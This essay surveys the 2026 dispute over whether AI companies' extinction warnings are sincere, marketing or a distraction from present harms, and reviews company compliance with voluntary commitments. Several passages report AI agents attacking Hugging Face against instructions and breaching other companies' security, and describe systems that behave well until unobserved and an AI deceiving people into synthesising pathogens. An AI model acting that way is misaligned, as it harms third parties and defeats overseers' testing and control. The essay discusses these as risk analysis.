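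Some of the coverage supports the critics' complaint about credulous journalism. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter answered "Wow. Oh my god." In the Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives': AI researcher quits Anthropic* (2026), the agency report correctly attributes the 10% estimate to Hubinger, but the summary box above it attributes it to Anthropic.

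Other journalists were suspicious from the start because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that she was shocked but that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" ahead of the two companies' listings, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*.

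Lichtenberg attributes the post's reach largely to a receptive audience, since public opinion had turned against data centers during the year. Better-known people had made Coxon's argument before. The post may also have started what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Such a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the 100 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right or that someone staged the panic.

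### Four claims in one accusation

Within a week Altman, Amodei and Musk had joined the calls for a slowdown, and critics had begun to reply. The journalist Kat Tenbarge published her reply on 12 September, Natasha Lennard hers in The Intercept on 14 September, and Richard Seymour his in the socialist magazine Jacobin on 16 September. Philip Ball replied in the British magazine Prospect. These critics and others make four claims, often together: that the warnings advertise the product, that the companies issue them for that purpose, that they draw attention away from present harms, and that they are false.

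Extinction warnings can work as advertising without being false, intended to help sales, or a distraction from other problems. When a label on a can of paint stripper warns that the contents burn skin, buyers can also infer that the product is strong. But the warning is accurate, the manufacturer printed it because the law requires it, and it doesn't stop anyone from noticing that the factory is polluting a river.

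In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Seymour applies the claim to AI, arguing that a technology that could destroy everyone also seems to deserve a massive share of society's resources. Serazio is more cautious in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), writing that the warnings "can double as" a pitch for the technology's power.

The warnings could plausibly work as advertising, but that depends on who is buying. A bank that wants software to answer its customers' letters has no use for a system that might escape its makers' control, so Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan is a bad advertisement to the bank. Investors and governments are a better audience because they pay for what AI may become. Only evidence can settle whether the warnings have brought in money from any of these buyers, and Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring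 Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that the threat of pauses makes the warnings terrible marketing.

### Whether the speakers mean it

Tenbarge (2026) makes the claim of a profit motive most plainly. The subtitle of *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* refers to "the billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Jones writes of "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism".

Several of the other critics don't go this far. Seymour has no doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, since people in technology have said such things for years. Three years earlier, Schneier on Security (2023) described those who warn of catastrophe as serious people who mean what they say. Ball thinks Silicon Valley cultivated a myth of very clever men making machines that other people can't understand, and did it so well that its leaders now seem to believe it. The computer scientist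 Cal Newport, who considers superintelligence a fairy tale, has come to think that a sincere commitment to futurist ideas drives much of the companies' irresponsible behavior.

Seymour calls the statement by a senior employee "officially sanctioned, even approved". But Hubinger gave the number as his own, Marks said he was writing in a personal capacity, and Anthropic declined to comment on the posts. Anthropic may have been happy to let them speak, but that is not the same as approving what they said, and it would have looked worse if it had forbidden them to speak.

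Seymour's better argument doesn't depend on a conspiracy. He asks why anyone would keep building something that they think has a one in ten chance of causing extinction, and answers that "the risk is the justification". Developers reason that if conscientious people don't build it, less conscientious people will. The fear becomes a reason to go faster and raise more money, especially for people who really feel it. Coxon gives nearly the same account of Anthropic's reasoning in his resignation thread, as does Marks when he explains why developers continue. Seymour and Coxon disagree, though, about whether the danger is real.

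Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* suggests a different motive, arguing that alarmed insiders mostly want people to accept AI as inevitable and discuss how to build it rather than whether to. The article admits that they may believe their own warnings, and makes a partial exception for Coxon, who quit. The argument also doesn't fit the more than 1,100 AI company employees who had asked the US government in July to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. It is a better criticism of the belief that a rival will build the technology anyway, which makes each company's participation seem inevitable to the people inside it.

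### The tobacco comparison

Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that debating whether the executives are sincere is a waste of time. Whatever they believe, she writes, talk of existential risk is a "highly convenient" way to avoid dealing with known harms. She finds the timing suspicious because the warnings came while people with different politics were uniting against data centers and AI in classrooms. Ball quotes a related complaint from Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, that people lose sight of where power lies when they build rules around a "future fantasy".

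According to this version of the charge, a warning can do harm even if its author is honest. But the charge needs evidence that attention to one danger reduces attention to the other. Lichtenberg's account of September suggests the opposite, that anger about data centers helped the extinction warning spread.

AlgorithmWatch published the most developed historical argument for the claim in April, months before Coxon resigned. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with a December 1953 meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York, where the heads of several US cigarette companies discussed the scientific findings against smoking. They decided to ask for more evidence instead of disputing the findings directly. "More research is needed" became the industry's answer to regulation, and other industries copied it. Kayser-Bril says experts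 for Meta and YouTube used it as recently as March 2026, in litigation over whether the companies had designed addictive products.

He argues that AI executives do something new by drawing attention to enormous future harms, whereas tobacco executives cast doubt on present ones. In 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Talk of civilizational collapse made those problems look small and suggested that only the makers of such powerful systems could control them. That September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American AI companies had designed.

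Kayser-Bril also cites a precedent from 2013, when Elon Musk promoted the hyperloop, a capsule-based transport system that existed only in theory. According to Kayser-Bril, Musk wanted to block California's plans for a high-speed train.

The two strategies make opposite claims about danger, but they could both delay rules on harm that is already happening. The comparison lacks evidence of intent by AI companies. Historians of the tobacco industry can quote its internal documents, including a 1969 memo that contained the line "Doubt is our product". Kayser-Bril cites no similar evidence for AI, and thinks the executives more likely noticed how well the story worked than agreed on it at a secret meeting.

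His evidence from March 2023 is also weak. He notes that none of the executives who called for a moratorium observed it, and he suspects that it had another purpose. But Musk signed the letter and then kept developing AI, which is evidence about Musk and not much evidence about the leading companies the letter asked to stop. Von der Leyen's speech shows that the extinction story reached a powerful politician, but not that she would otherwise have asked for stricter rules on discrimination.

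Kayser-Bril also points out that the nuclear industry, which knows more than most about catastrophic risk, always played the risk down. He takes this as a sign of how unusual the AI companies' strategy is. But the nuclear industry may equally have done so because warning people about its own reactors would hurt business. In that case, the AI companies' warnings need some other explanation, and one possibility is that they are sincerely afraid.

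### Whether the warnings are false

Seymour argues that the extinction story is wrong in principle. A large language model, he writes, is a fixed function that runs each time someone uses it, and has no more internal goals than a thermostat. Researchers who speak of its "goals" are describing a regularity in its output that helps predict what it will do. Proponents of the extinction story, he argues, then treat this description as a cause, a goal inside the machine that can generate further goals, such as avoiding shutdown and gathering resources, which eventually lead to killing people.

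Some people who warn about AI do mistakenly talk as if it had desires, but the fear doesn't depend on that mistake. A chess program wants nothing, yet it protects its king and takes its opponent's pieces because those moves help it win. People who fear advanced AI can argue that it might likewise gather resources without wanting them, because resources help with almost any long task. Whether current or future models would behave this way depends on what they can do, not on whether we call their behavior a "goal".

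Seymour also discusses a July 2026 test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a summary in the Italian weekly Internazionale, *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), he says that the programs hadn't rebelled but had done what their setup prepared them to do, because their makers had connected them to tools and loosened their restrictions. This is a fair correction to headlines about an escape, but it does less to address the standard worry of AI safety researchers, which is that a system will pursue the objective people gave it by means they didn't want.

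Other critics attack the numbers. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compares the extinction percentages that AI researchers quote to a late-night dorm conversation, because nobody has a method for calculating them. Jones notices that they are always round. Both are right that Hubinger's "greater than 10%" is not a measurement, though it reflects how worried a well-placed person is. But if nobody can calculate the probability, nobody has shown that it is low either, and a risk of extinction would deserve attention at much less than 10%. The Talking Points Memo article cautions against reflexively dismissing the warnings as more self-serving talk from the industry, a response it found mostly among left-leaning critics. Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon but still calls his account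 plausible and disconcerting.

Jones shows how hard it is to claim consistently that the warnings are false. After saying that there is no evidence for Coxon's warning, he writes that rogue AI building bioweapons or attacking critical infrastructure "poses serious risks". His complaint is therefore that the companies exaggerate the dangers and lose trust by doing so. He reports that whenever a company warns of a new catastrophe, people now wonder whether it is about to list its shares.

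### Doomers, boosters and *The AI Con*

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna combine most of these claims in *The AI Con* (2025). They describe chatbots as machines for extruding synthetic text, and they advise readers to ask what any product automates, who benefits and how it has been tested. Many products look shoddy when examined this way, but bosses can still use them to cut wages and staff, which is the harm that most concerns Bender and Hanna.

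In their account, "boosters", who expect AI to bring abundance, and "doomers", who expect it to bring extinction, share the key assumption that a machine with general intelligence is on its way and that its arrival will be the most important event in history. They disagree only about how it will go. Ball agrees that the distinction is less clear than people suppose, since both groups proclaim the technology's awesome power.

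This version of the charge extends to people with nothing to sell. In 2026, Senator Sanders held a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI" whose speakers included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The show notes for *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast (2026), describe the panel as part of his "descent into doomerism". Sanders has no AI company and wants to stop the development of more powerful models. If he is guilty of criti-hype, it is in Vinsel's original sense, as a sincere opponent who believes too much of what the industry says about itself.

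*The AI Con* doesn't allow that a product can be both oversold and dangerous. If the systems are weak, the book's questions are the right ones, and the extinction warnings are a waste of time. If the systems are strong, or soon will be, it still makes sense to ask who benefits, but the answer doesn't show whether people can control them. Some left-wing critics of AI also doubt this approach. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, worry that calling things hype, or calling doomerism advertising, is "dangerously inadequate". In the same month as Seymour's article, Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) treated AI's existential risks as a reason to confront the industry.

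### Tracing the fear to its ideologies

If the people who give the warnings are sincere and the warnings are false, something must explain why so many intelligent people believe them. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who once belonged to the longtermist movement, offered an explanation in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), published in the journal First Monday. The acronym lists seven overlapping movements:

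- transhumanism, which wants to improve human beings beyond their biological limits through technology;
- Extropianism, a libertarian form of transhumanism that took shape around 1990;
- singularitarianism, which expects machines to begin improving themselves beyond human understanding;
- cosmism, in its modern form a hope that people will merge with machines and spread through space;
- Rationalism, the community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on reasoning and AI;
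- effective altruism;
- longtermism.

Gebru and Torres trace these movements to the eugenics of the early 20th century. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In their view, the aim of improving the human stock survived in the dream of a superior "posthuman" species, which artificial general intelligence would help create. The seven movements shared people and money, and some of both went into founding the leading AI companies.

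The argument explains the fear of extinction as well as the ambition. Someone who believes that a well-designed superintelligence could give trillions of future people wonderful lives will see a badly designed one as the loss of all those lives, so the same people can rush to build the technology and also fear it. Seymour likewise calls malevolent superintelligence the "dark obverse" of the singularity. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) connects talk of catastrophe to the techno-utopian books of the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil.

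The standard objection is that this argument commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. Johannes Kepler searched for the laws of planetary motion partly because he thought God had arranged the heavens according to geometry and musical harmony, yet the planets do follow his laws. Gebru and Torres may have explained why Hubinger's circle came to worry about superintelligence decades before anyone could build one, but finding out whether it could kill us still requires examining the machines.

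The explanation also fits some people better than others. Hinton spent his career on neural networks, and for most of it he thought general AI was decades away. When he left Google in 2023, he said he now expected it sooner.

But the history does affect how much weight to give agreement. Several Anthropic researchers supported Coxon in September. These colleagues talked to one another and worked in a field that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had shaped. Their statements are good evidence for Coxon's claim about what people at Anthropic think, but much weaker evidence about the danger itself than the same number of independent opinions would be.

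Gebru and Torres also have an argument that doesn't depend on intellectual ancestry. Like Khlaaf and Myers West, they think nobody can properly test the safety of a system meant to do everything. They conclude that researchers should stop trying to build artificial general intelligence and make systems for particular purposes instead. Someone who fears extinction could agree, and Tegmark, whom Gebru and Torres would place among the people they criticize, also wants the companies to stop trying to build it.

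## The case for fearing both the companies and extinction

Many people who fear extinction distrust the AI companies as much as Gebru and Torres do. They object only to the inference that the warning is empty because the companies gain from it. They point out that the fear is older than the companies, that many who voice it have no stake in the industry, and that a speaker's motives don't determine whether a statement is true. Some writers on the left go further and argue that people who think the companies are reckless should be more afraid of what those companies are building.

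### A fear older than the companies

In a 1951 lecture Alan Turing said that once machines could think, we should expect them at some stage to take control. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, Turing's wartime colleague, described a machine that could design better machines than people can. He called it the last invention humanity would need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

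Nick Bostrom illustrated the worry in 2003 with an imagined machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. It has no ill will toward anyone, but it turns all the matter it can reach, including our bodies, into paper clips or the means of making them. He gave this example before DeepMind opened in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

The argument never convinced the Irish writer Mark O'Connell, which makes him a useful witness. In *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) recalls spending months among Bostrom's circle just over a decade ago, when AI was "basically an abstract notion" and its members were on the fringe. He thought their kind of rationalism could, at its extreme, amount to madness. Philip Ball, who rejects the warnings, also concedes in Prospect that they are "nothing new", citing Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the speeches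 of Stephen Hawking.

AI companies didn't make up the idea of extinction risk to sell chatbots. Richard Seymour came close to saying they did. According to the socialist science writer Leigh Phillips, Seymour posted on X in September that AI risk was "100 percent bullshit" and that the industry had spent more than a decade promoting it as a "PR game". For most of that decade, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were better known for the idea than any company was, and OpenAI didn't have a mass-market product until late 2022.

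The fear's long history doesn't clear the companies, though, because a company can profit from an old story as easily as from a new one. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That fear helped lead to OpenAI's founding, which fits Seymour's more careful argument that the risk serves as the justification for the race. Ball argues that the industry has exploited a long cultural tradition of stories about intelligent machines.

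### Speakers with no stake in the industry

Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, says that many of those who want stronger precautions are independent academics, regulators and whistleblowers. He names Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of a systemic risk to banks, and the UK government's AI Security Institute, which now focuses on cyberattacks and catastrophic risks.

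None of these people sells a chatbot, but Bailey was talking about bank infrastructure, and the institute tests models for dangerous abilities without forecasting human extinction. Their statements and work support the claim that advanced AI is dangerous, which is weaker than the claim that it will cause extinction. Phillips recognizes the difference and writes that one need not find extinction "especially plausible" to conclude that the dangers are greater than the skeptics allow.

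Fewer disinterested people warn about extinction itself. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) answers the suspicion that Evan Hubinger's estimate was "fear marketing" before Anthropic's share listing by pointing out that influential figures had given similar numbers for years. Geoffrey Hinton put the chance at 10% to 20%, Elon Musk as high as 20%, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Only Hinton's estimate helps against the charge, because Musk and Amodei run AI companies, while Hinton left Google before he began warning in public.

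Many published AI researchers also worry about extinction. In a 2023 survey, about a third of the 800 researchers whose answers the economics writer Noah Smith reproduces put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. Most of them were not raising money for a frontier company. They may still have liked to think their field was momentous, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. The survey therefore shows that the fear is common among people who know the technology, but not that their estimates are right.

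Researchers with no stake in the AI industry can still have a financial interest in AI risk. According to AlgorithmWatch, Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, had put $336 million into AI safety research by 2023. It also gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. People whose salaries depend on a danger have a reason to see it, and Lee Vinsel's complaint about academics whose grants follow the excitement applies here. But this interest differs from the one behind the charge that extinction warnings are marketing. A safety researcher on a philanthropist's grant earns no more when OpenAI sells more subscriptions, and some of these researchers don't want it to sell any.

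### What a motive can and cannot show

AI companies also have an interest in reassuring people. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that the prospect of extinction may keep us from dealing with AI's disruption of society today. Natasha Lennard made nearly the same argument in The Intercept. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and Marc Andreessen, who called the fear of extinction a category error, invests in AI companies. If a financial interest were enough to refute a claim, it would refute both men's claims, and the critics would lose some of their own arguments.

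A statement is weaker evidence when the speaker has an interest in making it. If Amodei would give his 25% estimate whether or not he had good reason to, we learn almost nothing from it, and a critic can set it aside. The probability then depends on the other evidence, which may put it high or low, so it is a mistake to treat his unreliability as proof that the risk is low.

AI safety writers' best answer to the charge that extinction warnings are marketing is the policies they ask for. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the Future of Life Institute's letter because he thought it asked for too little. His article in Time, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with governments tracking chip sales and prepared to destroy illegal data centers by airstrike. He and Nate Soares, who runs the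 nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for a halt again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Such a ban would stop the work that the warnings supposedly advertise. This defense works much better for Yudkowsky and Soares than for the heads of AI companies, who have asked for far less.

Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, argues that extinction warnings are bad marketing, though he likes the companies no better for it. He imagines a door-to-door salesman offering a microwave that would leave the whole family paralyzed and has a "2 to 25 percent chance" of destroying the human race. The low figure is an estimate of Altman's and the high one an estimate of Amodei's. Smith would see the salesman out and call the FBI. The analogy works for households, but investors might still want shares in the microwave company.

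Developers may make something so dangerous because they believe a rival will build it anyway. Smith suggests they may also hope that it will make them immortal if it doesn't kill them. That hope fits Gebru and Torres's account of the industry's ideologies, which begins with transhumanism.

Another weakness of the marketing charge is that almost anything a company does can confirm it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that nearly every version of the companies' pitch sounds suspicious. People who hear that today's AI will transform their lives find little in their own experience to justify the excitement, and people who hear that tomorrow's will be vastly more powerful ask why the companies are racing to build it. If Anthropic had said nothing about extinction and its staff's private fears had leaked, critics would have compared it to the tobacco companies, with good reason. A company's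 warnings can't be evidence of insincerity if its silence would have been too. Its spending, its lobbying and whether it keeps its promises are better evidence.

### The reply from the left

In February 2026 Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* accused the left of refusing to engage with the technology at all, though it granted that Bernie Sanders was an exception. It cited The Nation and The New Republic among the publications that agreed a language model only predicts the next word, and quoted the novelist Cory Doctorow's description of AI as a "spicy autocomplete machine". Its opening complaint, that the left had "completely abdicated" its part in the debate about humanity's future, came from an employee of OpenAI, which has a stake in that debate.

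By September there were more exceptions. Jacobin published Garrison Lovely's article about a way out of "AI doomerism" on 8 September, the day Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so it wasn't a reaction to the panic that followed. Lovely wanted to confront the industry over risks ranging from mass disruption of the labor market to security dangers.

Phillips's article appeared in the same magazine on 17 September, a day after Seymour's. He begins by conceding that crypto, blockchain and Mark Zuckerberg's Metaverse, which all came out of much the same part of Silicon Valley, were expensive disappointments. He also concedes that predictions of doom have failed, citing overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug, nanotechnology's "grey goo", and the black holes that some people thought the Large Hadron Collider would make. Someone who remembers all this has reason to be tired of warnings.

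But the story of the boy who cried wolf, Phillips points out, teaches that false alarms make people slower to respond to a real one, not that there are no wolves. He asks his readers to be willing to change their minds when the facts change, and says "such new facts" might include "the *actual presence of a wolf*". Even when a warning is plausibly criti-hype, the evidence should still be examined.

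The fable supports less than Phillips might like, because it shows only that the earlier false alarms don't disprove this one. They still bear on how often such alarms turn out to be true, and no prediction of human extinction has come true so far. (That record is less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be alive to observe one that had.) His new evidence is that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, against instructions, and that Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar incidents. These incidents were fairly serious, but nobody died.

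He doesn't want the left to trade one enemy for another. The question in the caption to the opening photograph in Jacobin is how labor power and state regulation can form a "pincer movement" against AI's dangers without dismissing whistleblowers as tech bros or construction workers as class traitors. The "class traitors" insult comes from a dispute on the left over data centers, which construction unions often welcome for the jobs.

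Nathan Robinson, the editor of the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, was skeptical of extinction warnings at the start of the month. Phillips quotes him asking on X how AI would kill "literally everyone on earth". "What's the mechanism?" he wrote, wondering whether a robot would set up a secret lab and make a virus. His magazine then published *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*. In the subtitle, the magazine says that AI clearly risks catastrophe "whether or not it will bring about our extinction" and asks why ruthless private companies should have such power.

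The title is a conditional, and a reader can accept it without believing in the danger. If someone at Anthropic thinks the product could kill everyone, they should not be making it. If they don't think so and say it anyway, they are frightening the public for money. A government has grounds to step in either way, without having to answer Robinson's question about the mechanism. Cal Newport reasons similarly without believing in superintelligence. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he takes the company's description of its own tools as weapons at face value and suggests that it may be Congress's turn to act.

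Josh Marshall, the founder of the liberal news site Talking Points Memo, cautioned left-leaning critics in an article on the site against reflexively disbelieving warnings about AI. He shared their suspicion of everything that comes out of the AI companies, but thought this disbelief fit too easily with their assumptions. He understood the warnings, at least those from people who seemed to be speaking in good faith, to mean that developers are quickly building something that acts far faster than any human and often does things they didn't intend.

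Marshall still thinks extinction is a "wildly unhelpful prism", even if the risk is real, because it makes every lesser danger look trivial. He would rather people consider a rogue system that seized the electrical grid of the Pacific Northwest and locked everyone else out. People can estimate how likely that is, and decide whether companies are building AI faster than they can learn to control it.

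### Why distrust should increase the fear

None of these writers sets out in full the argument that connects distrust to fear. It goes roughly like this:

1. AI companies are trying to build systems far more capable than today's, and they may succeed.
2. If people lost control of such a system, it could kill or permanently disempower humanity.
3. Keeping control would take safeguards that cost time and money, and sometimes a decision not to build.
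4. A company drops costly safeguards when competition makes them inconvenient, unless someone outside can stop it.
5. At present nobody outside can reliably stop it.
6. So if the companies succeed, they will probably do so without adequate safeguards (from 3, 4 and 5).
7. So a catastrophe is more likely than it would be if the companies deserved our trust (from 1, 2 and 6).

Critics of company self-governance already believe premises 4 and 5 and have spent years collecting evidence for them, and recent events have added more. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reports that Anthropic refused to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release. It also reports that a couple of weeks before Coxon's resignation became news, Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg took part in a meeting of G20 technology ministers where the US government promoted a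 "hands off" approach to regulation.

Simple arithmetic shows how distrust of the companies affects the estimated risk. Let *p* be the chance that companies build a system of this kind, *f* the chance that their safeguards fail if they do, and *d* the chance that such a failure kills or permanently disempowers humanity. The risk is *p* × *f* × *d*. The numbers below are invented.

| View of the companies | *p* | *f* | *d* | Risk |
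|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.5% |
| Reckless, but right about their technology | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 3% |
| Reckless, and exaggerating their technology | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.3% |

Someone who stops trusting the companies to take care, but still trusts their engineering, moves from the first row to the second, and the risk becomes six times as large. Someone who also stops believing the companies' claims about their technology moves to the third row and ends up less afraid than before. With these numbers, distrust increases the fear as long as *p* stays above 0.2 ÷ 6, or about 3%.

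The two sides of the left disagree here. Distrust of a company is a reason to raise *f* and a reason to lower *p*. Which reason is stronger depends on how much of our evidence about the technology's power comes from the companies. If nearly all of it does, Bender and Hanna are consistent. If outsiders can test the systems, a company's dishonesty is a much weaker reason to lower *p*, and the conclusion in step 7 follows.

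The most common way to reject the argument is to deny premise 1, that the companies may succeed. *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse*, from LPE Project, a network of left-leaning legal scholars, argues that the real risk to American jobs is an economic bubble inflated by AI hype, and that employers are using the threat of replacement to lower pay. Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, calls this the fallback of people who can no longer say that "it's just a silly parrot". He responds by citing investment figures, for example that four companies will spend three times the cost of the Marshall Plan on AI infrastructure in 2026. Those figures show what investors believe, and investors are often wrong. But a powerful technology can also be the subject of a bubble. Britain's railways kept running after their shares collapsed in the late 1840s.

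The blogger Scott Alexander, who has written about AI risk for years, defends premise 1 in an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker objects that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can increase without limit, because any system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander answers that a cruise ship is bigger than a person even though "size" is vague at the margins. He recalls that early models failed at questions such as how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. He predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, Pinker doubted it, and they did stop. He also cites research in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' test scores, not far from the 70.8% that Ren and colleagues found.

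This is good evidence that models tend to improve across the board, but weaker evidence of how far they will go. Alexander accepts that progress will level off somewhere, but argues that nobody has a convincing reason to expect it to stop just short of human ability. A contributor to the left-wing site ZNetwork makes a similar point about critics who find fault with a model's output and ignore how much worse its predecessor was. Premise 1 is only that the companies *may* succeed, so a critic who rejects it has to show that success is very unlikely, which is harder than showing that today's products disappoint.

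Robinson's question about the mechanism challenges premise 2, that losing control of such a system could kill everyone. Yudkowsky's 2008 paper *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* offers a mechanism that needs no robots. The machine works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories that make them to order, and uses payment or deception to get someone to mix what arrives. The first step looked remote then, and DeepMind's AlphaFold largely achieved it in 2020. The later steps lead to microscopic machines that nobody knows how to make. Marshall's objection applies here, which is that most of the insiders who predict doom know little about the fields in which they imagine it happening, and that the connections between a data center and the physical world are unclear.

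Yudkowsky would say the example only has to show that a clever system can act through people and businesses, since we can't expect to foresee the method something cleverer than us would choose. A novice can predict that a grandmaster will win without predicting the moves. The comparison works if the machine is that much better than we are, so premise 2 depends on how strongly we read "far more capable" in premise 1.

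Premise 3 is that control is expensive. Someone with more faith in markets could answer that companies want control anyway, because nobody buys software that disobeys. This probably holds for failures that customers notice. But a system that behaves well until it has the chance to do otherwise would pass every test a customer runs, so its maker would have no commercial reason to look harder.

A few people in the field don't think humans should try to stop AI from replacing them. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for results), has said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". He doesn't speak for the companies, but a progressive who asks whose interests a technology serves might expect the answer to include at least some humans.

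### Positions in between

A critic can also accept the whole argument and deny that the risk should come first. AlgorithmWatch comes close to this in its 2025 position paper, which rejects AGI as the sole focus. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object mainly to longtermism's arithmetic. They write that if even a 1% chance of extinction is multiplied by all the people who might ever live, no harm to people alive now can compete. They object that the probability is someone's opinion, since nobody can repeat the experiment like a coin toss, and that the calculation looks neutral but leaves out whatever is hard to count, such as dignity and the rights that no benefit elsewhere is supposed to outweigh.

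The fear of extinction does not depend on the argument about future generations. A 1% chance of killing the roughly 8 billion people alive today amounts to an expected 80 million deaths, more than most estimates for the Second World War. The objection that the probabilities are invented still applies. If the 1% could as easily be 0.01%, the expected deaths could as easily be 800,000, and neither figure would do much to help a government choose between priorities.

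Loi and colleagues also object that people who talk about AGI treat its arrival as inevitable, so that the public gets to discuss how to align it but not whether to build it. This is true of some executives, but Yudkowsky and Tegmark want to stop development, so they can hardly think AGI is inevitable.

Their most original point is that catastrophe could come about indirectly. Human rights violations weaken democracy, which leaves society unable to coordinate against existential threats. They call this path "comparably plausible" to AI misalignment and say that longtermists neglect it, perhaps because long causal chains are harder to model. They admit that showing such a bias would take empirical research, and they offer none for that or for their claim that the two paths are comparably plausible.

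Atoosa Kasirzadeh develops the idea further in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). Most discussion assumes what she calls a decisive risk, an abrupt and overt catastrophe such as a takeover by a superintelligence. She contrasts this with an accumulative risk, in which smaller harms from AI interact and weaken a society's ability to recover, until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. For example, a forged recording of a central banker could start a run on the banks. Trusted newspapers and a trusted government could correct the story by the evening, but nobody would believe the correction in a country where years of synthetic media and surveillance had destroyed that trust.

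On this account, the AI ethics community has been studying an existential risk all along, and someone who worries about extinction has a reason to care about manipulation, surveillance and the erosion of rights. But the two kinds of risk need different remedies. A ban on training more powerful models would do little about the forged recording, which existing systems can make. The accumulative account is also less clear than the decisive one about what counts as existential. Societies have recovered from plagues, wars and financial crashes, and it is hard to say how much damage would be past recovery. Without a threshold, an advocate could call almost any harm existential.

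Other critics on the left think even this gives the technology too much credit. Blix and Glimmer argue that AI is a series of political projects, and that hardly any problems would disappear if all the hype did. They would presumably say the same about the fear of extinction.

Public Citizen, the consumer group that Ralph Nader founded, now cites the danger of advanced AI in its arguments without taking a position on extinction. By late August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies had signed a letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for widespread AI-enabled cyberattacks and asking governments for more investment. In Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*, JB Branch, who directs its work on federal AI policy, replied that the companies' own systems had "breached security barriers and attacked other companies" while their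 lobbyists worked to weaken the rules that might have prevented it. He argued that if the threat warrants urgent government action, it also warrants binding rules and independent oversight.

Branch accepts the letter's warning, because the incidents had happened and involved named victims, and uses it against the people who issued it. A year or two earlier, a consumer advocate might have dismissed such a letter as hype. Branch's argument for binding rules doesn't depend on any forecast about superintelligence, but it leaves open what the rules should forbid. Either a law that makes companies pay for the damage their agents do or a ban on training the next model would satisfy it.

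## Whether AI companies keep their voluntary promises

Critics of company self-governance argue that AI companies keep the promises that demand little of them and rewrite the ones that become burdensome. The companies have made enough promises since 2023 to test this claim.

### What companies promised governments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies signed on over the following year. Among other things, they promised to have testers attack their models, to protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to label AI-made images and sound.

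In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the White House's own wording. They counted only evidence that the companies had published themselves by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

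The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

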